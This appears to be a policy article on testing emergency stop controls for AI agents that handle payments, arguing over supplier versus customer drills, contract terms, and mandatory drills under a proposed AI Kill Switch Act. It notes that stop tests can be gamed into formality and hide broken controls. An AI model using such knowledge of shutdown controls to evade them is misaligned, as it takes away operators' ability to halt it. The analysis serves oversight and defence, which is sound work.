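The supplier's test doesn't show the invoice company what happens to payments already in the bank's queue, because the supplier's test bank may release them differently. It also doesn't cover a second agent that the customer added, or show whether the customer's engineer has a working password at night. The supplier may not be able to revoke all of the agent's access. Under the October practices, an organisation should revoke the credentials it controls. The invoice company issued the agent's bank login, so it has to cancel that login itself.

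After an incident, a supplier's statement that it has fixed the model is also only a first step. The Mitiga executive advises customers to replay the incident against their own monitors and review every permission before they turn the agent back on. He points out that the supplier can see its agent's requests, but only the customer can see their effects.

A supplier with thousands of customers can't hold a separate drill with each of them, and most customers would learn the same things about the stop command. It makes sense for the supplier to test what all its customers share and for each customer to test its own connections. The supplier's certificate should state the version, the settings and the point at which timing ended, and list any blocked tests. The customer can then focus on what the certificate doesn't cover.

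The contract has to cover some of this, because a customer has little power to demand it during an emergency. The NIST workshop identified a need for stronger terms on incident notifications and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. The invoice company should ask for notice before the model changes, a contact who can stop the service at any hour, prompt notice of incidents, and the supplier's help with one drill a year.

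### Whether the law should require drills

The best argument for mandatory drills is that they could produce evidence that is comparable across suppliers. One supplier can now advertise a stop time of four seconds, measured to the moment the screen shows "stopped", while another reports three and a half minutes, measured to the moment the last payment leaves. The second supplier looks slower even if the two systems are identical. A law could define the effective stop and require every supplier to measure it the same way. It would also protect a careful company from losing business to a competitor that saves money by never testing.

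Opponents of required tests expect companies to treat them as a formality. When a regulator specifies a test, companies have reason to build a stop that passes that test, and passing every week can hide a broken control, as it did at Salem. The nuclear emergency rules address this by requiring plants to vary their scenarios so that staff can't learn the expected response in advance. AI regulators could specify what is measured but let an independent checker choose the scenario. This would make the tests much harder to prepare for, though their results would be slightly harder to compare.

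Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. If a drill takes four people half a day each at $100 an hour, it costs $1,600, and five drills a year cost $8,000, not counting the test environment. That is reasonable for an agent that could lose $90,000 in one batch, because the drills would pay for themselves by preventing one such loss every 11 years, but not for an agent whose worst mistake would cost $500. A law should therefore base the duty to run drills on the harm a system could do rather than on the size of the company, since a small firm can run an agent that controls dangerous machinery.

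Companies also worry that a mandatory report would give attackers a list of weaknesses. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. That would protect the details, but if the government published nothing, customers couldn't compare suppliers, which is the main benefit of a common test. The regulator could receive the full record and publish only the verdicts, the measured stop times and the number of blocked tests, after giving companies a short period to repair serious faults.

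A legal requirement for regular drills is justified where a failed stop could injure people or cause large losses to outsiders, because those people can't inspect the emergency stop or choose a safer supplier. The law should require companies to report every planned test, and should penalise them for hiding a failure or leaving it unrepaired, not for finding one. If a failed drill led to a fine, companies would choose the easiest drill the law allowed. For systems whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, voluntary practices and the customer's contract are probably enough.
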